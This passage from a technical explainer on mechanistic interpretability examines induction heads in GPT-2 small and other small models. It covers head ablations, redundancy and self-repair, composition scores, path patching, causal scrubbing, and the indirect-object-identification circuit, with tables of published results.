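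In the first run, the same removals worsened performance on addition by about 0.27 nats (0.412 − 0.139), so much of what these heads do seems to be useful for both tasks. A task that GPT-2 small does well without copying would be a better comparison than addition, which it cannot do. In DistilGPT2, the chosen heads did pass the specificity test, with a difference of 0.492 nats and $p = 0.001$, so the method can detect a specific effect.

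### Why the known induction heads are missing

The five heads that Huang found are L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0. None is on the list of six induction heads from layers 5 to 7, and three are in the first layer, where the two-head induction mechanism is impossible. Huang does not claim that they perform induction.

The four early heads may be useful for almost everything. Every later layer builds on what they write, so removing one can disrupt many computations. The damage to addition supports this explanation. Or they may help with copying in particular, by preparing information for the induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a case in another model, where removing one earlier head greatly weakened a later induction head's attention to the right tokens. Neither explanation fits L11H0, which is in the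 last layer and has only one MLP after it.

The task may also be too short to require induction. Each prompt contains four words and then repeats three of them, so the answer is always the word that hasn't been repeated. A model could find it by raising the logits of all four words and lowering those of the three repeated ones. The answer is also always four tokens back, which is the same weakness as in an induction score with a fixed block length. Longer blocks of varying length would solve both problems.

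The remaining possibility is that the heads are redundant. GPT-2 small has at least six induction heads, and if the others can compensate when one is removed, no single head will look important. Huang's experiment could not detect this because it removed heads one at a time and averaged their effects, instead of removing five together.

The best supported explanation for why the four early heads are at the top is that they do general early processing. This does not explain why L5H5 is absent, since a head can matter for copying even if others matter more. An experiment that started from the induction score helps explain its absence.

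### Removing the top induction head

In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) zeroed the head with the highest induction score in each of eight small models and measured the change in performance on a synthetic copying test. Saldaña Ulloa also zeroed the MLP in the same layer and, for comparison, 24 random heads. In the table, a positive number means that the model copied less well. The last column shows how many standard deviations the top head's effect was from the average random head's.

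| Model | Top induction score | Effect of removing the head | Effect of removing the MLP | Distance from random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 0.946 | 0.097 | 0.258 | −0.09 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.935 | −0.056 | 0.123 | −1.50 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.964 | 0.009 | 0.109 | 0.08 |
| OPT-125M | 0.937 | 0.466 | 0.144 | 9.57 |
| OPT-350M | 0.949 | 0.039 | 0.096 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.869 | 1.413 | 2.158 | 0.89 |
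| Pythia-160M | 0.978 | 1.652 | 0.650 | 4.25 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.971 | 0.094 | −0.270 | 2.07 |

GPT-2 small copied very slightly better without its top induction head. In the other two GPT-2 models, the effect of removing the top head was also negligible or indistinguishable from that of removing a random head. Removing it had a clear effect in Meta's open model OPT-125M and in two of the three Pythia models.

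OPT-125M is a good comparison because it also has 12 layers of 12 heads, and its top head has almost the same induction score as GPT-2 small's, 0.937 against 0.935. Removing the top head did substantial damage in OPT-125M but none in GPT-2 small. Two heads can therefore score almost the same on the attention test even when one model depends on its head much more than the other does.

Pythia-70M shows why the comparison with random heads is necessary. Removing a random head from this model often did about as much damage as removing its top head, so the top head's effect is not strong evidence, even though it was three times as large as in OPT-125M. Pythia-70M has only 48 heads, so perhaps it can spare few of them. With 24 random heads, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/25, or 0.04, and all three clear results have that value. The random heads also came from any layer, which makes them a weaker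 control than Huang's layer-matched heads.

In five of the eight models, including all three GPT-2 models, removing the MLP did more damage than removing the head. Saldaña Ulloa therefore avoids claiming that attention matters more than MLPs for copying. The comparison is uneven, since an MLP in GPT-2 small has about 24 times as many weights as one head, but the result is still a reason not to treat the top induction head as the place where copying happens.

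### Two heads that each look unnecessary

Redundancy between heads would produce the GPT-2 small result. Suppose two induction heads each add 4 to the logit difference between " Jordan" and " Brown", in favor of " Jordan". Nothing else favors either name, and the heads do not affect each other.

| Heads removed | Logit difference | Probability of " Jordan" | Loss of log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
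| None | 8 | 99.97% | 0 |
| A | 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 |
| B | 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 |
| A and B | 0 | 50% | 0.693 |

Removing either head alone raises the loss by 0.018 nats, and the model still gives the right answer a probability close to 1. Removing both leaves the model at chance and raises the loss by 0.693 nats, about 19 times the sum of the two separate effects (0.036 nats).

Removing either head in this example halves the logit difference, so that measure would have revealed the redundancy. But suppose head B is a backup that writes nothing while A is present and adds 4 to the logit difference when A is missing. The logit difference is then 4 in the intact model, 4 without A, 4 without B, and 0 without both. In this case, removing one head at a time can't show that either head matters, whichever measure of the model's output is used.

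Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that such cases undermine the idea that a head has an importance of its own, because the effect of removing head A depends on whether head B is present.

An independent project found some evidence of this in GPT-2 small by measuring how often the model's output repeated recent tokens. Most heads, including induction heads, made little difference when removed individually. Removing the top six induction heads together raised the repetition rate by 0.31, while removing six random heads changed it by $-0.02$. The effect peaked after about four heads were removed and then declined, possibly because the output was becoming too disordered to repeat anything. One would expect removing heads that continue repeated patterns to make a model less repetitive, and the project did not establish why the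 opposite happened. Because it measured repetition in generated text rather than copying accuracy, the result shows that the heads' effects are not additive, but not that the heads are backups for one another in induction.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a similar threshold in LLaMA-3.1-8B, a much larger model. Removing one induction head had very little effect on pattern-recognition tasks, but removing more than three left the model unable to recognize the patterns.

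Removing heads in groups would address this, but there are far too many groups to try. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and about 11 billion sets of six. The induction score is most useful here, because it suggests which heads might perform the same function. A researcher could remove the six listed induction heads together and compare the damage with that from removing six other heads, three from layer 5, one from layer 6 and two from layer 7. There are 41,580 such matched sets, more than enough for a good control. Removing the induction heads one by one, in order of score, would also show how many the model can lose before copying fails.

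### Later components that compensate

Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that took over copying names when the researchers removed the heads that usually did it. They suspected that the backups arose because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that a model trained without dropout can still compensate for a removed layer. They tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. For each attention layer, they compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they remove the layer and let everything after it respond.

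In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also deprive later layers of information they need. When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18, for instance, layer 20 contributed more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less when it was already reduced. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues conclude that a small ablation effect is not good evidence that a component is unimportant.

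Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour in single heads and on ordinary text, in several families of models that included GPT-2. They define self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the right token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

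If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair. It was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Part of this has nothing to do with backup heads. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$, and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head whose output goes straight to the logits,

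$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

If the correct token has a logit of 10, a head supplies 0.5 of it, and removing the head shortens the stream by 5%, then $S/S'$ is about 1.053. The first term is $+0.526$, the second is $-0.526$, and the logit does not change. Rushing and Nanda say that a change of around 5% is unsurprising for a head in the last layer. As a rough guide, they estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rescaling also raises the logits of rival tokens, so it affects a logit difference less than a single logit.

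Another reason to avoid zero ablation is that it tends to change the length of the stream most. This does not hold for every head. In GPT-2 small, Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing had an extreme effect for one last-layer head, while all the methods had similar effects for another. They suggest using a different replacement or holding $S$ fixed during the ablation.

However, self-repair may not be what hides the effect of removing induction heads from GPT-2 small. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to be self-repaired, perhaps because models need them on nearly every text. If that is right, Saldaña Ulloa's result is better explained by several induction heads always being active and together contributing more than the model needs, as described in the table above. One could check this by measuring the other induction heads' direct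 effects before and after removing L5H5. A rise would mean that the other heads are compensating, while no change would mean that they already contributed enough without L5H5.

Compensation can also happen during a model's normal operation, when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families each layer partly cancels what the previous one wrote. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so results about compensation in newer models may not apply to it.

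### A ladder of causal claims

Huang arranges claims about a component in order of strength. The right-hand column applies each one to an induction head.

| Claim | What it would take to show it |
|---|---|
| Correlation | The head attends to the right token when text repeats |
| Decodability | A simple classifier can read the next token from the head's output |
| Intervention effect | Removing the head makes copying worse on new prompts, by more than removing matched heads does |
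| Specific causal contribution | The damage is greater for copying than for unrelated tasks |
| Mechanistic role | Further experiments show what information the head uses and how it turns that into a prediction |

An induction score supports only the claim at the top of the table. Huang's five heads in GPT-2 small reach the third level but not the fourth, because they failed the larger specificity test. In Saldaña Ulloa's experiment, GPT-2 small's top induction head did not reach the third level, although the top heads of OPT-125M and Pythia-160M did.

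The levels do not have to come in this order. A researcher could work out exactly how an induction head finds its match and copies the next token, and still see no effect from removing that head alone, because five others do the same thing. For redundant heads, the third and fourth claims make more sense when applied to the group.

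## Finding the earlier heads that make induction possible

To show that a head has a mechanistic role, researchers must find out what information it uses and where that information comes from. An induction head relies on an earlier head to record at " Jordan" that " Michael" came before it. In GPT-2 small, the best-supported candidates for this earlier head are L4H11 and L2H2. Researchers could not have found them using the induction score, because a head that always attends to the previous token scores zero.

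### Three kinds of composition

Composition means that a later head uses an earlier head's output. Suppose the earlier head has attention pattern $A^{(1)}$ and OV circuit $W_{OV}^{(1)}$. At position $j$ it adds

$$o_j = \sum_{m \le j} A^{(1)}_{jm}\, W_{OV}^{(1)} x_m$$

to the residual stream, so the later head reads $x_j + o_j$ instead of $x_j$. Substituting this into the later head's attention score gives four terms:

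$$8\,s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}^{(2)} x_j + \underbrace{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}^{(2)} o_j}_{\text{K-composition}} + \underbrace{o_i^{\top} W_{QK}^{(2)} x_j}_{\text{Q-composition}} + \underbrace{o_i^{\top} W_{QK}^{(2)} o_j}_{\text{both}}.$$

K-composition changes the later head's keys at each position it might attend to, while Q-composition changes its query at the current position.

V-composition leaves the later head's attention alone and changes what it moves. When the later head attends to position $j$, it also picks up what the earlier head wrote there:

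$$\sum_{j} A^{(2)}_{ij}\, W_{OV}^{(2)}\, o_j = \sum_m \big(A^{(2)}A^{(1)}\big)_{im}\; W_{OV}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}\, x_m.$$

The right-hand side has the same form as the output of a single head, with attention pattern $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$ and OV circuit $W_{OV}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}$. Researchers call such a pair a virtual attention head. For instance, two previous-token heads joined this way move information from two tokens back. K- and Q-composition do not simplify like this, because their effects go through the softmax.

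### Induction through the keys

The standard account of induction uses K-composition. In "When Michael Jordan met James Brown, Michael", the first " Michael" is at position 2, " Jordan" is at position 3, and the second " Michael" is at position 8.

1. At position 3, a previous-token head attends to position 2 and writes a version of " Michael" into the residual stream. The stream at " Jordan" now also contains the information that " Michael" came before it.
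2. At position 8, the induction head computes a query from the second " Michael".
3. The induction head's key at position 3 picks up what the previous-token head wrote there. The K-composition term is $x_8^{\top} W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} x_2$, which compares " Michael" with " Michael". At " Brown", the same term compares " Michael" with " James".
4. If the matrix $W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$ gives high values when the two tokens are the same, the induction head attends to " Jordan". Its OV circuit then raises the logit of " Jordan".

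This match does not depend on the attended token's identity. The head uses " Jordan" only in the last step, when it copies the token.

The copying can't be as exact as this account suggests. Each head in GPT-2 small passes information through 64 dimensions, while the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and the residual stream at " Jordan" must hold both names. One set of experiments on a two-layer attention-only model suggests that the copies are rough. The experiments compared random sequences containing A B … A with shuffled versions in which B rarely followed A. Two of the results would not occur if heads copied exactly. Induction helped almost every token, but it helped some far more than others. It also made tokens whose vectors resembled B's more likely, by roughly half as much as B itself.

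### Induction through the queries

Olsson and colleagues report evidence in GPT-2 of the route through positions that Variengien mentions. They call it pointer arithmetic.

At the second " Michael", in position 8, an earlier head attends to the first " Michael" and copies that token's position vector, $p_2$, into the stream. The induction head builds its query partly from this vector. Its QK circuit shifts the position forward by one, so a query containing $p_2$ matches a key containing $p_3$. The head then attends to " Jordan" without comparing the two copies of " Michael", because the earlier head has already matched them.

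| | Through the keys | Through the queries |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier head | previous-token head | duplicate-token head |
| Where it writes | " Jordan" | the second " Michael" |
| What it writes | " Michael" came before this token | the earlier copy is at position 2 |
| What the induction head matches | the current token and each position's preceding token | position 3 and each position's own number |

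The query mechanism requires position information in the residual stream, which GPT-2's position vectors supply. Olsson and colleagues' own models supply positions separately to the queries and keys, so these models cannot use the mechanism. Olsson and colleagues discuss GPT-2 in one short passage, without naming any heads, giving measurements, or specifying which of the four GPT-2 models they examined.

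The induction score cannot tell the two mechanisms apart, so researchers have to examine the connections between heads.

### Looking for connections in the weights

A composition score measures how well a later head's weights line up with what an earlier head writes. For K-composition it is

$$C_K = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F},$$

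where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Replacing $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ with its transpose gives the Q-composition score, and replacing it with $W_{OV}^{(2)}$ gives the V-composition score. If the later head ignores every direction in which the earlier head writes, the product is zero and so is the score.

The score cannot exceed 1 because, as *formalizing composition* points out, the norm of a product is never larger than the product of the norms. A score of 1 is unrealistic, though, since both heads would have to concentrate entirely on one shared direction. If the earlier head writes equally strongly in 64 directions and the later head reads exactly those directions, all equally strongly, the two are perfectly aligned but the score is only $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$.

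Unrelated heads still score above zero because random directions overlap slightly. For random matrices of GPT-2 small's width, the score is about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. Researchers usually estimate this baseline from random matrices of the same shapes and subtract it. The useful range is therefore narrow, and a score of 0.1 could indicate a strong connection.

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair has three composition scores. These scores provide a quick way to list candidates, but a high score only shows that the later head could use the earlier head's output. On real text, the earlier head may write very little at the positions that matter, or other inputs may have more influence on where the later head attends. The score also ignores sign, so a connection that makes a head attend to matching tokens can have the same score as one that makes it avoid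 them.

A low score is not conclusive either, because the formula covers only the direct route between two heads. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces the induction circuit of a small trained transformer through the first MLP. The second attention layer gets both its queries and its keys from that MLP, rather than getting its keys directly from the first attention layer. A composition score for the two attention layers would miss this route.

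Composition scores are also easy to compute incorrectly. The first published diagram of them, for a two-layer attention-only model, showed only one important connection, from a previous-token head to the keys of the induction heads. The code had a bug because, to save time, it reordered the matrices in a way that preserves eigenvalues but not the Frobenius norm. The corrected diagram kept the original connection and added others, showing that two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens. The buggy code happened to measure something very specific to induction, which made the circuit look simpler than it was.

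One way to test a ranking based on weights is to remove its top components. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's neurons, the individual units inside the MLPs, by the strength of their combined K-, Q- and V-composition with five induction heads, then removed the highest-ranked ones.

| Neurons removed | Share of the benefit from induction lost | Same number of matched random neurons |
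|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 300 | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 19.5% | 0.1% |

The ranking identifies neurons that matter, but it takes the removal of 1,000 of them, or 2.7% of the model's neurons, to eliminate a fifth of the benefit. This also raises the loss on ordinary text by 0.11 nats. The study concludes that induction heads get most of their input from other heads. The strongest neurons are mostly in layer 4, the same layer as L4H11. That layer's MLP runs after its attention heads, so these neurons could be modifying L4H11's output before the induction heads in layer 5 receive it.

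### Path patching

Path patching tests whether a model uses a connection. Wang and colleagues developed it while studying prompts about two people. One prompt opens with "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends with "John gave a drink to", so the right answer is " Mary". The token " John" repeats, and " went" follows its first occurrence, so induction heads at the second " John" attend to " went". Later heads use the induction heads' output to avoid predicting " John".

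If these induction heads use K-composition, some earlier head must have written at " went" that " John" came before it. To test whether L4H11 does so, Wang and colleagues needed a replacement prompt without that information. They used the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name appears twice. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
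2. Run it on the original prompt again, fixing every head at its saved output except L4H11. Give L4H11 its output from the replacement prompt, and let the MLPs and normalization respond.
3. During this run, record the keys that the induction heads would compute at " went". They differ from the original keys only because of L4H11.
4. Run the model on the original prompt a final time, insert the recorded keys, and let everything after them respond normally.
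5. Measure how much the logit difference between " Mary" and " John" has changed, and average this over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

In the final run, L4H11 has its normal output, and only its influence on these keys has changed. Ablating L4H11 would also disrupt everything else that uses the head. Fixing the other heads in the second step blocks indirect routes, in which L4H11 affects the induction heads through another head. It does not block routes through MLPs, so a "direct" effect in this method may include some of their processing.

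Repeating the procedure for each earlier head ranks the possible sources for the keys. Changing the receiver in the third step from keys to queries or values tests the other kinds of composition.

### The previous-token heads in GPT-2 small

Two heads, L4H11 and L2H2, stood out for lowering the logit difference when Wang and colleagues patched the induction heads' keys. Both attend mainly to the previous token.

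Wang and colleagues then tested all 144 heads on random tokens, using a previous-token score, which is a head's average attention to the position immediately before the current one. L4H11 and L2H2 scored highest. The agreement with path patching is good evidence because the two methods are quite different. Path patching picked out the heads by their effect on a task about names, regardless of where they attend, while the random tokens contained no names or grammar.

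Wang and colleagues also removed the heads from their circuit for this task. The circuit has 26 heads, and they ran it with every other head's output fixed at its average. The table combines several of their results.

| Heads removed from the circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 3.10 |
| L2H2 | 2.28 |
| L4H11 | 1.75 |
| L2H2 and L4H11 | 1.31 |
| All four induction heads in the circuit | 0.97 |

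Removing the two previous-token heads does 84% as much damage as removing the four induction heads. This fits the idea that the previous-token heads matter mainly because the induction heads depend on them. Removing both previous-token heads lowers the logit difference by 1.79, less than the 2.17 sum of their separate effects, so the two overlap somewhat. L4H11 matters more than L2H2, but neither makes the other unnecessary. These figures come from the isolated circuit, and the full model might compensate for the missing heads in ways the circuit can't.

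The main induction heads in these experiments were L5H5 and L6H9. L4H11 and L2H2 are the obvious candidates to test as inputs to GPT-2 small's other induction heads, such as L5H1 and L7H10, but the results do not establish that they feed those heads too.

### Is the query mechanism also at work?

Wang and colleagues looked for the Q-composition that Olsson and colleagues had reported. They patched the induction heads' queries at the second " John" and found no significant effect from any earlier head.

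The test should have been able to detect pointer arithmetic. No name repeats in the replacement prompt, so a duplicate-token head has no earlier copy whose position it could supply, and patching in its output from that prompt would remove the pointer. The null result is therefore evidence that L5H5 and L6H9 rely mainly on their keys in these sentences.

It is weaker evidence that the queries contribute nothing, because a small contribution can have little effect on attention after the softmax when another contribution is large. Suppose K-composition adds 6 to the attention score for the correct position, Q-composition adds 1, and the seven other positions score zero.

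| What remains | Score for the right position | Attention to it |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 99% |
| K-composition only | 6 | 98% |
| Q-composition only | 1 | 28% |

Removing the Q-composition barely changes the head's attention, even though the Q-composition is present and points to the right token. Redundancy could also hide its effect. Wang and colleagues list three duplicate-token heads in their circuit, L0H1, L0H10 and L3H0, and if each can supply the position, patching them one at a time may have little effect.

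*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) gives some reason to keep looking. It ranks the earlier heads that compose with each head in GPT-2 small, leaving out layer 0. For induction heads, duplicate-token heads have a median rank of 2 and previous-token heads a median rank of 4, where a lower number means stronger composition. Pointer arithmetic would need duplicate-token heads to connect to induction heads through the queries, but the ranking combines all three kinds of composition, so the connection could equally run through the keys or values. When the study includes layer 0, the duplicate-token heads in that layer move to the top even on prompts without a repeated name, so strong composition, at least for those heads, does not show that the model is using a repetition.

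Another possibility is that Olsson and colleagues examined a larger GPT-2, or an induction head in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues did not patch. A more decisive experiment would use repeated random tokens and patch all the duplicate-token heads at once. It would also measure each induction head's attention directly, because a small change in attention may not show up in the logit difference between two names.

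For now, K-composition from L4H11 and L2H2 is the better-supported explanation for L5H5 and L6H9. Pointer arithmetic could plausibly also contribute in GPT-2 small, and it may be the main mechanism for some other head.

### How much the two-head account explains

Even when researchers have identified both heads, the standard account may leave out much of what the induction head uses. The best measurements of this come from two-layer attention-only models, which have no MLPs and far fewer possible paths for information than GPT-2 small.

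In the Redwood Research replication, the simple induction pattern recovered about 65% of the loss difference from removing the induction head. That experiment replaced the head's attention pattern, so it tested where the head attends but not how it computes where to attend.

Redwood researchers examined this with causal scrubbing, which tests a hypothesis about which parts of a computation matter. They keep the head inputs that matter under the hypothesis, replace the others with their values on unrelated text, and measure how well the model still predicts. If the hypothesis is right, the replacements should not make the predictions worse.

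Their model had two layers of eight heads, including two induction heads. They evaluated it only after tokens for which repetition is a particularly useful guide to what comes next. The model's loss on these predictions was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads' outputs came from unrelated text. The score for a hypothesis is the share of this gap that it restores:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160},$$

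where $L$ is the loss after scrubbing.

The researchers started with the simplest hypothesis, the standard account, which holds that the induction heads' queries and values come only from token embeddings and their keys come only from a previous-token head attending exactly one token back. They then made it progressively more complicated. Each row in the table shows the recovery from scrubbing the queries, keys and values separately, and then all three together.

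| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the other first-layer heads, using their attention on unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also keep the real attention of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

The standard account recovered barely a third of the loss. Its values were nearly right, so its explanation of copying holds up fairly well. The largest error was in the queries, which it treats as the simplest part.

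This is probably because several first-layer heads attend heavily to the current token and transform its embedding in a predictable way, and the induction heads learned to work with the transformed version. Removing the first-layer heads leaves the query in a form the induction heads weren't trained on. This is Q-composition but not pointer arithmetic, because this model keeps position information out of the residual stream.

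The four heads in the last row are the previous-token head and three heads that attend to copies of the current token at any position. Keeping their real attention recovers 91% of the loss but shows little about what they contribute. The researchers therefore tested a more specific claim, that the three heads behave as if they always attended to the current token itself. This is nearly true in the first layer because every copy of a token has the same embedding. When the researchers replaced the three heads' real attention with attention to the current token alone, and simplified the previous-token head again, the hypothesis still recovered 86%.

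Part of the remaining error came from the previous-token head, which does not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", it attends from "ve" past the apostrophe to " I". At a full stop, it gives more attention than usual to the current token. Distinguishing these cases from ordinary ones raised the recovery to 89%.

The 35% and 65% figures are compatible because an induction head can attend mostly where the simple rule predicts while using many more inputs than the standard account includes. The experiments also used different baselines and selections of text, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

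The standard account probably does no better in GPT-2 small, where L5H5 has 60 heads and five MLPs before it. Path patching showed that L4H11 and L2H2 are important sources for L5H5's keys, but not that they are the only important sources or that the query is just the current token's embedding.

### Why rankings of single heads miss the previous-token heads

L4H11 and L2H2 contribute to induction by changing where another head attends. Most rankings score a head by its own attention or output, so they tend to find the induction heads and miss the earlier heads they depend on.

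A more general ranking has the same difficulty. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* scores heads by how much their output depends on the particular text, without testing for induction or any other task. For each head, it first measures $W_{st}$, the average attention from token $s$ to token $t$ over a large collection of texts in which both appear. To predict the head's attention in one text, it takes these averages for the tokens present and rescales them to add up to 1:

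$$\hat A_{st} = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t'} W_{st'}}, \qquad \hat z_s = \sum_t \hat A_{st}\, \mu_t.$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average vector that the head moves from token $t$, and $\hat z_s$ is the predicted output, called the mean field. The formula needs an adjustment if a token occurs more than once. The prediction ignores word order. The head's output will be close to it if the head treats each pair of tokens as it usually does, but may not be if the head responds to a pattern in the text.

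Induction heads do depart from it. When the study repeated passages of 128 tokens, L5H1, a known induction head in GPT-2 small, showed the largest rise in deviation of any head in the second copy. In Pythia-160M, the correlation between heads' deviations and their induction scores was near zero early in training and peaked at 0.71 around the time induction heads formed.

To rank heads over ordinary text, the study averages each head's actual output $z_s$ and its predicted output over all contexts that end in the same token. It then compares the two averages:

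$$S_s = 1 - \cos\!\big(\bar z_s,\ \bar{\hat z}_s\big).$$

The method subtracts the part common to all tokens before taking the cosine. A head's final score is the mean of $S_s$ over the tokens. L5H5, L6H9 and L7H10 are among the top 20 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads.

A previous-token head scores low on this measure, even though the mean field predicts its attention badly in any single text. Suppose the token before " York" is " New" in 90% of texts and " of" in the other 10%. In each text, the head puts all its attention on whichever token is there, while the prediction spreads attention over every token present. But averaged over many texts, the head's output is about 90% what it moves from " New" and 10% what it moves from " of". The averaged prediction is similar because it comes from the head's average attention. The errors in individual texts therefore cancel, and the head appears to do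 nothing that depends on context.

L1H2 is an exception because it usually attends to the previous token but is in the top 20. The study found that this head mostly moves the attended token's position rather than its identity. A head that attends to the previous token therefore doesn't always score low, and two heads with similar attention patterns may supply different information.

Direct logit contributions and pattern-preserving ablations also miss previous-token heads, because they leave out a head's effect on later attention. A full ablation includes that effect but doesn't separate it from the head's other effects.

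The previous-token score finds these heads easily and is a sensible way to choose candidates. Like the induction score, though, it shows only where a head attends, not whether an induction head uses its output. One test of this that takes little compute is to remove a candidate and measure the induction scores of later heads again. If removing L4H11 lowers L5H5's score much more than removing other heads from layer 4 does, L5H5 probably depends on L4H11. Removing candidates together guards against redundancy. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight or nine previous-token heads together in models with about a billion parameters, which reduced accuracy on an induction test to nearly zero.

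## Following induction heads into a larger circuit

L4H11 and L2H2 give the induction heads L5H5 and L6H9 information about the previous token. What L5H5 and L6H9 contribute to a prediction depends on the task. The best-studied case is indirect object identification, for which Wang and colleagues traced a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small. The circuit's induction heads help the model choose the right name but do not predict it themselves.

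### The task

Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the model should continue with " Alice", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates, with the two names in either order in the opening clause. Every template starts with a word that isn't a name, here "Then", so each name follows a space and both copies of " Bob" are the same token.

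GPT-2 small nearly always gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one, with an average difference of 3.56. Its accuracy is 92% on the *MIB* benchmark, which uses its own prompts and counts an answer as correct only if it has the highest logit of all tokens.

The induction rule gives the wrong answer here. The last token is " to", which appeared earlier in "went to the store", so induction at that position predicts " the". A rule that works is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

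### The 26 heads

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, using path patching to find the heads that affect the answer, then the heads that affect those, and so on. The table lists the classes roughly in the order information moves. The S in "S-Inhibition" stands for the subject, the person who gives the drink.

| Class | Heads | Works at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
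| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | " went" | first " Bob" | records that " Bob" came before " went" |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | second " Bob" | first " Bob" | signals that the name is repeated, and where |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | second " Bob" | " went" | adds to the same signal |
| S-Inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | final " to" | second " Bob" | makes Name Movers attend less to " Bob" |
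| Name Mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | final " to" | " Alice" | raises the logit of " Alice" |
| Negative Name Mover | L10H7, L11H10 | final " to" | " Alice" | lowers the logit of " Alice" |
| Backup Name Mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | final " to" | varies | mostly matters when the Name Movers are missing |

The Name Movers give the right name 59% of their attention on average. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the residual stream at various names through each head's OV circuit and looked at which logits it raised most. The name itself was in the top five more than 95% of the time for each Name Mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The Negative Name Movers lower the logit of the name just as reliably. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit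 its loss when it is wrong.

The task depends on MLPs as well as the 26 heads, and the circuit keeps every MLP running. Removing all the MLPs after the first one leaves the full model with a logit difference of $-1.1$, which means the wrong name gets a higher logit than the correct one.

### What the induction heads pass on

The induction heads' output affects the answer in two steps. The S-Inhibition heads, at the final " to", attend to the second " Bob" and read this output through their values. They then change the Name Movers' queries, so that the Name Movers attend to " Alice" instead of " Bob".

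The S-Inhibition heads could be passing on which name or which position to avoid. To distinguish these possibilities, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' output with the same heads' output on altered sentences and measured the logit difference between " Alice" and " Bob".

| Name in the signal | Original position | Position of the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Original (" Bob") | 3.55 | −0.99 |
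| A random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name (" Alice") | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Changing the position alone is enough to make the model prefer " Bob", while changing the name alone only halves the logit difference. Wang and colleagues summarize the results as

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{name}},$$

where $s_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position and $-1$ for the other one, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 1, 0 or $-1$ for the three rows of the table.

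The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing both groups' outputs with their outputs from sentences where the position was changed did at least 88% as much damage as changing the S-Inhibition heads directly. Using sentences with different names but the same positions did less than 8% as much. Lengthening the start of the sentence made no difference, so the signal probably encodes how far back the first " Bob" is, not its absolute position.

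Ordinary copying could also explain the induction heads' part in this. Moving " Bob" to the front, as in "Bob and Alice went", also changes the token after it from " went" to " and". An induction head would then write " and" instead of " went", and the S-Inhibition heads might respond to that difference. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads' output comes to carry position. Sentences in which the same token follows both names, such as a list with commas, could help settle this.

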